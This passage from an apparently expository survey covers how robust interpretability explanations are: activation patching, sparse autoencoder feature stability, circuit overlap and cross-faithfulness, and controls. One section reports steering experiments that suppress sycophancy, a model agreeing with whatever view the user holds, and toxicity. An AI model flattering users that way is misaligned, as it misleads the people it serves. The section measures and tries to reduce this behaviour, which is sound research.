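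The check also needs a low-end control. A larger Qwen model passed with 85%, but patching in random noise also restored 20.5% of its failed answers, so some of its apparent recovery doesn't come from clean information.

In the two models from the main set that passed the check, sensitivity and causality ranked the layers in nearly opposite orders (correlations of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3). A researcher who picked the layer that changed most would have chosen one where restoring the clean state helps little. Among the models that failed the check, Mistral showed a similar correlation (−0.75), but Qwen (0.03) and Gemma (0.39) did not.

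The evidence is weaker than these correlations suggest because neighbouring layers have similar scores. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that a model's layers carry about as much information as three to five independent points. With five independent points, the chance of getting either a perfect match or a perfect reversal by luck is 1 in 60, so their reported p-value of less than 0.001 looks too low.

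The Phi-3.5 figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of that model, which puts both the largest divergence and the highest recovery in early layers. The figure and the description can both be true if the divergence spikes in the first layer or so, drops, and then rises slowly, because a rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of a spike.

The repair scores don't match either of the other two well. Labiosa and colleagues say that the layers flagged by the diagnostics were the worst places for an adapter. But in Phi-3.5, patching recovered the most at layers 1–8, and adapters on layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 points for one on layers 10–14. It is safer to conclude that a high patching score didn't identify a good place for a repair. No adapter helped much, and the largest gain in the three models with usable results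 was 1.1 points.

### Layer profiles and the homophone exception

The shape of the sensitivity curve was more stable. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, the divergence peaked in the early layers and fell by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, it grew with depth, and at the last layer it was no more than about 5% below its peak for typos, scanning errors, spacing errors, swapped capitals and speech-like errors.

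Homophones, such as "there" for "their", were the exception. With these, the divergence shrank by 35% to 40% in the second group of models too. A study that used only homophones might have put all five models in one group.

Labiosa and colleagues then tried three new edits (inserted characters, swapped characters and hits on neighbouring keys) on one model from each group. The gap between the groups remained, with a final divergence of 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and 0.066 to 0.105 in Llama-3. But these edits belong to the same perturbation family as the ones that had already given matching results. The finding changed with homophones, the only edit in the study that replaced whole words with other real words. The profiles therefore hold across character-level damage, but there is little evidence about other kinds of perturbation.

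A large divergence doesn't mean a large loss of accuracy. On the three new edits, Llama-3 diverged more than Phi-3.5 but kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

### When a model recovers from damage

Models often answer correctly despite a damaged prompt. The main experiments in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* used small transformers without MLP blocks, trained only on clean number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8". The researchers corrupted some of the numbers and patched in clean activations at either corrupted or uncorrupted positions.

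In the first layer of the ten-layer model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on prompts with replaced or misspelled words, though the depth of the reversal varied with the task.

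Both ends of this pattern follow from the architecture. In the first layer, an uncorrupted position has nearly the same activation in both runs, so patching it can change little. After the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction. The depth at which the crossover happens is informative, and it varied, so a claim that the model relies on a particular word under corruption must include the layer.

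It also helps to analyze separately the corrupted prompts on which the model recovers and those on which it fails. In the small model, the activation at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its clean version when the model recovered, but the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. The difference was less clear in the pretrained models, where the two groups often stayed close together under mild corruption. Even so, a simple classifier could tell corrupted prompts from clean ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers, so a model can give the same answer even when its internal state is clearly different.

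### Sparse autoencoder features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study learned features instead. To find these features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network, on the activations of one layer. It scores each activation against a dictionary of thousands of features, sets most of the scores to zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features that remain. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the list of active features serves as a readable description of what the model is representing.

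Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token in a prompt and counted how many of the most active features remained among the most active. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. After an adversarial edit, only about 20% to 30% remained. They had chosen pairs of unrelated prompts that shared less than 30% of their features (35% for the smaller Gemma model), so changing one well-chosen token could alter a prompt's features about as much as replacing the whole prompt with an unrelated one.

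Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym changed the list less, leaving 66% to 73% of it intact (a Jaccard overlap of about 0.49 to 0.58). The synonyms never deactivated the few strongest features that Li and colleagues tracked, so the features that changed were further down the list.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the top 20 features before and after edits of three sizes. The table gives the Jaccard overlap, averaged over layers, for sparse autoencoders on five models.

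| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These low overlaps are worst cases and may not correspond to any real sentence. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for a set of rewordings, took the range of each coordinate, and searched the whole box of values inside those ranges. If two rewordings give the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which neither produces. Real rewordings may therefore change the feature list much less than the overlaps suggest. Li and colleagues' figures are better evidence about actual text, because each of their edits produces a prompt that someone could type.

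### A changed explanation can be correct

A faithful explanation should change if the model computes its answer differently on the altered input, so these results may not count against the explanations. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made this point about feature attribution in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. Researchers had found pairs of similar sentences with the same predicted label but very different attribution scores, and concluded that the attribution methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues replied that small edits can change a model's reasoning, as adversarial examples had long shown, so the two sets of scores might both be right.

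Ju and colleagues consider an unchanged prediction very weak evidence that a model's reasoning also stayed the same, though it is the evidence usually offered. A classifier reduces a long computation to a few possible labels, so with two labels, a model that reasoned completely at random would still give the original and perturbed inputs the same label half the time.

In one of their own experiments, they trained a model on multiple-choice reading questions, then deleted the question and left only the passage and the options. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. An unchanged answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the question all along or reached the same option in another way once the question was gone.

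There is also some reason to expect models to perform a different computation on damaged text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* found that corruption leaves a clear trace in the activations even in the earliest layers. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for "typo heads" by comparing how concentrated each head's attention is on misspelled and clean text. If some heads do specialise in reassembling misspelled words, a good explanation should include them for a misspelled prompt but not for the clean one. But the method always selects the heads with the largest difference, so being selected doesn't establish that a head repairs anything.

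Ladner and Althoff accept that the objection applies to their own results. In the model they studied most closely, 21% of the single-synonym edits changed the next-token prediction, so in those cases, at least, something in the model changed as well as the feature list.

The objection doesn't rescue every unstable explanation, though. It says that a change might be correct, and that possibility can be tested.

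### Separating the two cases

A first step is to compare the model's full output distributions on the two inputs instead of its top answers, because two distributions over 50,000 tokens are much less likely to agree by chance than two labels. If the distributions differ substantially, the model's behavior has changed and the explanation should probably change too. Prompts where they nearly match are worth testing further, because a large change in the explanation is more suspicious there. Even on these prompts, the model may have computed the two distributions in different ways.

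The next step is to keep the model and the inputs fixed and vary the explanation tool. Any instability that depends on the tool can't come from the model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, did this with sparse autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. A small example with k = 2 shows what can go wrong:

| Feature | Score on the original | Score on the reworded text |
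|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| B | 3.02 | 2.98 |
| C | 2.99 | 3.01 |

Features A and B are active on the original text, and A and C on the reworded text. The two sets have a Jaccard overlap of only 1/3, although no score moved by more than 0.1. The model's representation has hardly changed, but small score changes across the cutoff altered which features count as active.

Huang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. When the text was paraphrased, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. When they trained autoencoders with k increasing from 32 to 128, the chance that a rarely active feature survived a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%. GPT-2 and the paraphrases stayed the same, so the autoencoder must have caused the fall. Changing how they trained the autoencoder also raised the survival rate of rare features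 by 8.8 points on new texts.

In practice, we can sort the features that disappear after an edit by how far above the cutoff they were before it. Losing a feature that was barely active is little evidence of a real change in the model, but losing one that was far above the cutoff is stronger evidence.

Ladner and Althoff made a similar comparison between sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from sparse features, and transcoders, which use such features to imitate an MLP block. After a single synonym substitution, the overlap in GPT-2 was 0.37 with the autoencoder and 0.79 with the transcoder. In Gemma 2, the order reversed, with 0.78 for the autoencoder and 0.57 for the transcoder. The two tools describe different parts of the computation, so they needn't agree exactly, but using only one would have led to the wrong conclusion about which model's features are more stable in general.

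They also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to match the model more closely. This cut the guaranteed limit on its reconstruction error by about 90%, but they could still prove survival for only two or three of the top 20 features. They attribute this to the model's lack of robustness. That may be right, but a proof has to cover every point in the box, so many more features could survive real rewordings.

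Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the model's activations to detect one broad concept per dataset, such as whether a review is positive, then tested them on the prompts with adversarial edits. The edits raised the rate at which the classifiers missed the concept by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by less than 2.5. The broad meaning was therefore still present in the model when most of the feature list had changed, which suggests that the change in features came from the autoencoder. But a yes-or-no concept is as coarse as a predicted label, so the rest of the activation could have changed a great deal without the classifier detecting it.

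The most direct test is to intervene on the altered input. Suppose that an explanation of clean prompts names head A, and the same method applied to misspelled prompts names head B. The researcher ablates each head on the misspelled prompts and records how far the logit difference falls:

| Drop from ablating A | Drop from ablating B | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | The model still uses A, so the new explanation is wrong |
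| 0.1 | 2.0 | The model has switched to B, so the new explanation is right |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | The model uses both, so the new explanation is incomplete |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither matters, or each covers for the other |

In the last case, ablating both heads together distinguishes the two possibilities. The conclusion in the second row also depends on A having mattered on clean prompts, so the researcher should run the same ablations there. If the behavior already depended on B rather than A on clean text, the model hasn't switched from A to B, and the original explanation was wrong.

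Ablation doesn't require a prompt to match a clean one token by token, as patching from a clean run does, so it works for typos and the other edits that Chan and colleagues couldn't patch. With mean ablation, the average should come from other misspelled prompts, because an average over clean ones would also remove whatever the misspelling added. The result still depends on the replacement value, so a switch from A to B is more convincing if it appears under both mean and resample ablation.

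## Designing a test across several perturbation families

Two perturbations can give different results for reasons unrelated to how the model works. One may be harsher than the other, the resulting circuits may differ in size, or the two runs may have used different prompts. A researcher has to rule these reasons out, so most of the work comes before the first run:

1. Write down the claim and what would count against it.
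2. Choose perturbation families that fail in different ways.
3. Match their severity.
4. Add controls.
5. Run the same discovery method under each family.
6. Compare the sets of components.
7. Test each set under the other families' perturbations.
8. Compare every difference with the spread from new seeds.

With three families and five seeds, this takes 15 discovery runs and 45 evaluations.

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each written as one letter, and these models learn to fill in masked letters. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with a few letters changed. The researchers masked a letter in one copy and looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that let the model recover it from the other copy. Their main model, ESM-3 (1.4 billion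 parameters), gave the right letter 99.0% of the time when the copies were identical and 79.0% when they differed.

### The claim and what would count against it

Different results count against different claims. "These ten heads do the copying" is about which components matter, so finding a different list of heads under another perturbation counts against it. "Ten heads are enough to do the copying" is about function, so it survives a different list if the heads on either list can do the copying. "The copying happens in the late layers" could survive even if most of the heads change, as long as the new ones are also in the late layers.

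The claim also needs a numerical threshold, such as "the circuit found with token replacement will keep at least 85% of its faithfulness under noise and under mean ablation". Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes it easy to call any result a success. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, fixed the thresholds before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome. The study varied seven choices in circuit discovery on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, including the ablation, the corruption and the metric. It then reduced each circuit to a short description, such as "early layers, distributed". Mahale had decided to call the description unstable if it differed in more than 20% of pairs of analyses, and it differed in 73%.

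### Families with different faults

Token replacement misses whatever the original and altered prompts have in common, noise can disrupt the mechanism being studied, and mean ablation leaves constant signals in place. If a finding survives all three, none of these faults alone can explain it. Testing with three strengths of noise would be much weaker because they share the same fault. In the same way, black, grey and blurred baselines ranked image attribution methods similarly, but a wider set of baselines changed the ranking.

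Edits within one family can also differ in what they reveal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not detect the induction heads of the indirect object circuit when they used a name swap, so a plan that includes token replacement should include more than one kind.

Pomerants and colleagues used four methods to corrupt the copy that did not contain the masked letter. The table shows what each method does to the segment KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG.

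| Corruption | Result | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Swap each amino acid for the most similar one | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | Rough biochemistry |
| Swap each for the least similar one | CDCCCDWPDIRWPWDI | Length only |
| Shuffle the segment | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | The set of amino acids |
| Mask the segment | All letters masked | Length only |

The similarity scores come from BLOSUM62, a table of how readily evolution replaces one amino acid with another. The four corruptions have different faults, but all alter the same segment, and the researchers always filled in the rest of the model with activations from the corrupted run. Agreement among them is therefore no evidence that a result would hold under zero or mean ablation.

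### Matching severity

A harsher perturbation will usually flag more components, so the researcher has to match the perturbations for strength. This means matching their effect on the output, since nobody can say what noise level equals a 50% masking rate.

Pomerants and colleagues corrupted 20%, 50% and 100% of the segment by swapping letters for similar ones, swapping them for dissimilar ones, or masking them. They measured how far the model's accuracy and its probability for the right letter fell. Corrupting 20% had a smaller effect, while swapping half the letters for dissimilar ones did nearly as much damage as corrupting the whole segment. They then used four corruptions of comparable severity for circuit discovery: swapping all the letters for similar ones, swapping half for dissimilar ones, shuffling, and masking the whole segment.

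Some pairs of perturbations cannot be matched in their effect on the logit difference. Reversing the names in an indirect object prompt flips its sign, which noise rarely does because it doesn't supply a wrong answer. Noise is better paired with a prompt that uses three unrelated names, which leaves the logit difference near zero. The researcher can then adjust the noise until the average logit difference under noise is also near zero, and check that the two perturbations change the answer on a similar share of prompts.

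If the families can't be matched well in severity, it helps to run each one at two strengths. If changing the strength within one family alters the circuit as much as changing the family does, severity alone may explain why the circuit differs between families.

Every family also has to be tested on the same prompts. Pomerants and colleagues kept only sequences where the corruption changed the model's prediction, which is sensible for a single corruption. With several families, that rule could select different prompts for each one. Keeping only the prompts where every family changes the prediction avoids this, though the researcher should report how many prompts that removes.

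### Controls

Corrupting any part of an input may worsen a model's predictions, so the first control is to corrupt a part that should be irrelevant if the claim is true. Pomerants and colleagues applied each corruption to a control segment on the opposite side of the masked copy, at the same distance from it as the real repeat. They left out sequences that were too short to contain a control segment. Every corruption worsened predictions substantially more when applied to the repeat than to the control segment, so the model was relying on the repeat rather than on nearby text in general. The effect was weaker in natural proteins than in random sequences, perhaps because natural proteins contain other clues to the missing letter.

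The second control is a random set of components with the same number of each type as the circuit. ESM-3's circuit for inexact repeats averaged 158 of the 1,152 attention heads and 46 of the 48 MLP blocks. Two random circuits with that mix would share about 32% of their components, because nearly every MLP block is in both, compared with 17% if they were drawn without regard to type. Reporting overlap separately for heads and MLP blocks keeps the MLP blocks from inflating the result.

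A test that finds no difference also needs evidence that it could have found one. To provide this evidence, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained models with two separate mechanisms and calculated the smallest advantage that their transfer test would detect four times out of five. This was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. Where an edit changes the number of tokens, restoring every layer at once checks that the patching works.

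### Comparing the sets of components

Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, and each discovery run keeps the 10 with the highest scores. Each new seed draws a fresh sample of prompts from the same source.

| Comparison | Heads shared | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement, two seeds | 9 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Token replacement and noise | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| Two random sets | About 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |

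Two random sets would share four or more heads less than 1% of the time, so the overlap between the two families is unlikely to be chance. But a new seed changes only one head and a new family changes six, so the choice of family affects the list. If two seeds had shared only five heads, an overlap of four between families would be little evidence that the family matters. The list may also vary more between seeds under noise than under token replacement, so each family needs its own seed comparison.

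Now suppose the second method keeps 40 heads, including all 10 from the first. The Jaccard overlap is again 0.25 (10/40), but this time the second circuit contains the whole of the first. Recall, the share of one circuit's components that also appear in the other, shows the difference. It is 100% for the first circuit and 25% for the second. The 100% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a random set of 40 heads would contain 40% of the first circuit on average.

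Mahale's study shows that differences in circuit size can badly distort overlap. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. About a third had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Pairs of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit made up 18% of all pairs, and their overlap could not exceed 0.1%.

Circuit size also affected the descriptions. Among circuits of equal size, the descriptions differed in 27% of pairs, down from 73% in the pooled data. Descriptions of random circuits differed in 42% of equal-sized pairs, so the real circuits were more stable than chance, although the random circuits had looked more stable in the pooled data.

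In the protein study, replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. Circuits from the other three corruptions contained most of the same components plus others, especially for inexact repeats. Jaccard overlap would have counted these extra components as disagreement.

Pomerants and colleagues used the same BLOSUM62 table to generate the corruption and to find neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, so the corruption could have made those neurons look important. As a further check, they repeated the search with shuffled segments, which do not depend on the table, and found 83.29% of the neurons again. Among neurons that matched a biological grouping, they found 73.5% again.

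They conclude that the patterns do not depend on the original corruption. That holds for most of the neurons, but the figure is lower for the biological ones, as one would expect if the corruption had inflated the importance of some of them.

Variation between the study's seeds gives a rough baseline for the 83%. The main neuron analysis covers the 3,394 neurons that appeared in at least four of five seeds, out of 9,461 that appeared in any, so an average run finds at least 80% of them. If the shuffling comparison started from the same 3,394, changing the corruption lost few more neurons than changing the seed would have. If it started from every neuron found in a single run, 83% would be more impressive, because many of those neurons do not recur even under the same corruption.

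### Testing each circuit under the other perturbations

Circuits with different heads may still perform the same function, so the next step is to test each circuit under the perturbations that were not used to find it. The scores below are invented and continue the example with 100 heads. Each row is a 10-head circuit, and each column is a way of replacing the activations of the other 90 heads. In this example, circuits from different seeds of one perturbation family differ in score by up to 0.05.

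| Circuit found with | Token replacement | Noise | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Noise | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Mean ablation | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Columns can differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is with the circuit that the column's own perturbation produced.

- **Token replacement.** Under noise, this circuit scores 0.84 against 0.88 for the noise circuit, or 95% as much. Under mean ablation, it also reaches 95% (0.86 against 0.91). Both shortfalls are within the seed spread, so the circuit passes the 85% threshold even though it shares only four heads with the noise circuit.
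- **Noise.** This circuit reaches 61% and 55% of the home circuits' scores under the other two perturbations. It works only under the perturbation that produced it, perhaps because some of its heads matter only when the input is noisy.
- **Mean ablation.** This circuit does well under token replacement (97%) but poorly under noise (68%). It may lack heads that supply a constant signal, which mean ablation provides for free and noise disrupts.

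Percentages of the home score are misleading if the home circuit barely works. If the home score is only 0.10, a circuit that scores 0.10 under another perturbation reaches 100%. The table should therefore also include the raw scores and a row for random sets of 10 heads.

Pomerants and colleagues tested each protein circuit under the corruptions used to find the others, and all the circuits kept comparable faithfulness. The small circuits were the informative cases, because a large circuit can pass by including more of the model. The small circuits did well even under corruptions that had produced larger ones, so the larger circuits' additional components were not necessary. The researchers conclude that the corruption affected how compact a circuit was more than which mechanism it captured. A claim about the mechanism would therefore have passed this test, but not a claim about how many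 components it needs.

Faithfulness can also favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many circuits of equal size by swapping some components of published circuits for others. For each pair of circuits, they checked which one more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts when resampled activations replaced those outside the circuit. On the year task, they counted correct answers instead. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which faithfulness, scored by KL divergence, favoured the circuit that did worse on the new prompts.

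| Task | Faithfulness with resampling | With the mean | With zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the year task, faithfulness measured with zeros did about as well as chance at choosing the circuit that answers better. However, Geng and colleagues always measured the answers with resampling, so the last two columns show disagreement with resampling, but not that resampling is right. This objection does not apply to the first column, where both measurements used resampling and still disagreed in 4% to 8% of pairs.

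Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replaced activations, which change the inputs to the circuit's components. When they restored selected activations from the intact model, 96 of 100 persistent reversals disappeared. They chose those 100 cases, so the result doesn't give a rate for reversals in general. Recording both each circuit's faithfulness and how often it gives the full model's answer would at least reveal such conflicts.

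### When the edges change and the behaviour does not

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) is a less reassuring case than the protein study. Its method builds a circuit from sparse autoencoder features and uses it to suppress a behaviour. It connects two features in neighbouring layers if both are active on the same prompt and they point in similar directions. It then keeps the 30 connections most specific to target prompts, such as toxic text, relative to contrast prompts. Finally, it averages the directions of the connected features in each layer and steers the model away from those averages.

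The contrast prompts serve the same role as the corrupted run because they determine what counts as specific to the behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, Saadatinia and colleagues compared the original circuit with four others. For three, they changed only the contrast prompts, and for the last they also redrew the target prompts. Overlap is the overlap with the original circuit, and reduction is the fall in the average score for toxicity or sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed).

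| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New draw, same source | 0.818 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |
| New random split of target and contrast prompts | 0.429 | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.073 |

With general web text, the toxicity circuit kept only 4 of its 30 connections, but steering with it still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 before. The difference could be noise, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.03 with 50 test prompts. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the stability to the averaging, since different features can have a similar average direction.

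The method failed on sycophancy when the contrast prompts came from Wikipedia and web text. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the new contrast prompts were not, so the comparison could no longer separate sycophancy from the question format. Even a new sample of contrast prompts from the original source cut the reduction from 0.070 to 0.014. A random split with almost the same overlap kept the full reduction, so overlap did not predict which circuit would fail.

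In the seed comparison, the circuits from two random splits overlapped with each other by 0.765 on toxicity, but with the original circuit by only 0.429 on average. The Wikipedia circuit's overlap of 0.364 looks like a large change when compared with the first figure, but like little more than the effect of a new seed when compared with the second. Two splits are too few to say which comparison is fairer.

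The toxicity result is also weak evidence that the circuits capture the same mechanism, because almost any steering seems to reduce toxicity. In a separate test on the same model and prompts, Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random projection. Toxicity still fell by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method at the same strength. On sycophancy, the random version produced no usable text. This random control belongs in every such comparison, because a behavioural test can't distinguish good circuits from bad ones if both pass it.

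### Choosing a measure and reporting the worst case

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do two circuits of equal size contain the same components? | Jaccard overlap | Falls when the sizes differ |
| Does one circuit contain the other? | Recall in both directions | Rises with the size of the containing circuit |
| Do two methods put all the components in the same order? | Rank correlation | Many unimportant components can dominate it |
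| Does a circuit still work under another perturbation? | Cross-faithfulness | Larger circuits pass more easily |

The main measure depends on the claim. A claim about specific heads needs Jaccard overlap or recall, and a claim about function needs cross-faithfulness. Rank correlation suits studies that score every component and have no natural cutoff. If only the top of the ranking matters, the researcher can calculate the correlation over only the components that either method ranks in its top 20, for example.

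Average scores can also hide differences in which prompts two circuits get right. If two unrelated circuits are each right on 70% of prompts, they will both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In Mahale's study, pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits do not carry out the same computation, unlike those of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

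Researchers should report the worst score beside the average, because a respectable average can hide a low score. In the invented table, the mean-ablation circuit averages 0.74 under the two perturbations not used to find it, but its worst score is 0.60. The token-replacement circuit averages 0.85, and its worst score is 0.84. It is also useful to name the perturbation that gave the worst score, because a reader may care about that one in particular.

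The lowest of several scores is low partly by luck, and this effect grows with the number of scores. If each score has a random error of 0.03, the lowest of six will be about 0.04 below their average even when the perturbation makes no difference. A fair test therefore compares the lowest score across perturbations with the lowest score from the same number of new seeds.

### Benchmarks with several kinds of edit

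Writing several good edits for every prompt takes time, but some are already available in the MIB benchmark. Mueller and colleagues supply eight edits for each indirect object prompt, seven for arithmetic, nine for simple multiple-choice questions and four for science questions. Seven of the indirect object edits combine three changes: new random names, a swap of the first two names, and a switch of which name repeats. The eighth replaces the repeated name with a third one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, notes that each prompt's edits are fixed to keep evaluation consistent.

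MIB's circuit ranking, however, uses only the eighth edit for the indirect-object task, so a high rank doesn't show that a circuit would hold up under the other seven. MIB's second track, on where models store particular concepts, uses three edits for this task. For the other tasks in that track, the main results average over the kinds of edit, which can hide a failure on one of them.

Researchers can use the remaining edits to fill in a cross-faithfulness table, but they should first check how each edit affects the answer. For example, swapping the first two names turns "After Nick and John … Nick" into "After John and Nick … Nick". The answer is still "John", so this edit is suitable for testing a circuit but not for finding one.

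### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation predicts what the model will do when someone edits the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that produces such tests from real conversations:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
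3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function, randomNum(max, min), and wrongly said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The explanation that the model was following the names and not the arithmetic therefore predicted the effect of several different edits.

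Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that an edit changes the behaviour. They label a claim true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it moved it by at most 15, and they drop those in between. The gap helps because the rates are noisy. With 30 answers before and after the edit, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are not easy to spot, since the agent had selected each of those edits as promising enough to try.

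They used these claims to test three tools that read a model's activations: sparse autoencoders and two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated whether each claim was true, with or without one of the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For one tool, an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect.

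The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours leave unusual content in the activations, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually visible in the prompt. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. The result does not extend to patching or ablation, which the predictors could not use because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

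A circuit study could use the same format. Before running any edits, the researcher would list which ones should change the behaviour if the circuit is right and which should not, then count the correct predictions for each perturbation family. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reused CHIVE to generate training data, sensibly hid each edit's effect from the model that described the edit, so that the effect could not bias the description. That model saw only the original and edited conversations.

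## Deciding what agreement or disagreement means

Suppose a search for the indirect object circuit includes head A when the researcher adds noise to the second "John" in "John and Mary … John". When the researcher replaces that "John" with "Mary" instead, the search leaves head A out. This could happen for four reasons:

- The perturbations ask different questions, because they remove different information.
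- One perturbation broke the model's normal working.
- The estimates are noisy, and head A is close to the cutoff.
- Several circuits do the same job, and each search found a different one.

### Telling the four causes apart

Each cause has a short check. The results below are invented, and effects are changes in the logit difference.

| Possible cause | Check | What would point to this cause | Result |
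|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimate | Measure A's effect under both perturbations on the same prompts | The interval for the average difference includes zero | Difference of 0.7, interval 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Broken model | Clamp later neurons to their natural range and repeat the noise experiment | A's effect largely disappears | Effect falls only from 0.8 to 0.7 |
| Different questions | Replace the second "John" with "Alice", which removes the repetition without using noise | A has an effect here too | Effect of 0.7 |
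| Several circuits | Keep the circuit from the name swap and set the rest of the model to its values on the "Alice" prompt | It does as well as the noise circuit | Scores 0.50, against 0.88 for the noise circuit |

Here the perturbations test different things. Head A responds when a name repeats. Noise and "Alice" both remove the repetition, but the swap to "Mary" keeps it, so patching with that swap can't detect A. Neither result is wrong, and the researcher has learned something about what A does from the disagreement.

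If instead A had no effect with "Alice" and clamping removed its effect under noise, we could infer little about normal text from the noise result. Causes can combine, so all four checks are worth running even if we find a cause with the first one.

Whether a difference could be noise depends on how the researcher calculates the interval around it. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of an image classifier on the same inputs and interventions, and estimated a difference of 0.033 between them. A method that assumes the scores vary as much as possible gave a margin of error of 0.067, so the true difference could have been zero. A method that adapts to the actual variation gave 0.016, which rules out zero. An interval may therefore include zero only because the method makes it too wide or the sample is too small. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake by adding prompts until a difference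 appears, since ordinary intervals are not valid when checked repeatedly. Asiaee's intervals allow for repeated checking.

Two tests can also disagree because their perturbations differ in strength, and comparing seeds won't reveal this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared patching one component at a time with patching two together. In 105 of 185 runs, patching two together seemed to give weaker evidence about some possible mechanism. But the joint patches had used only the replacement values, while the single patches had covered a wider range, extending past both the clean and replacement values by up to half the distance between them. When Kadu and colleagues gave both the same range, the count fell to 9. Comparing two halves of the single-patch data could not have exposed the problem, since both halves had the same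 range.

### Agreement between perturbations that share a flaw

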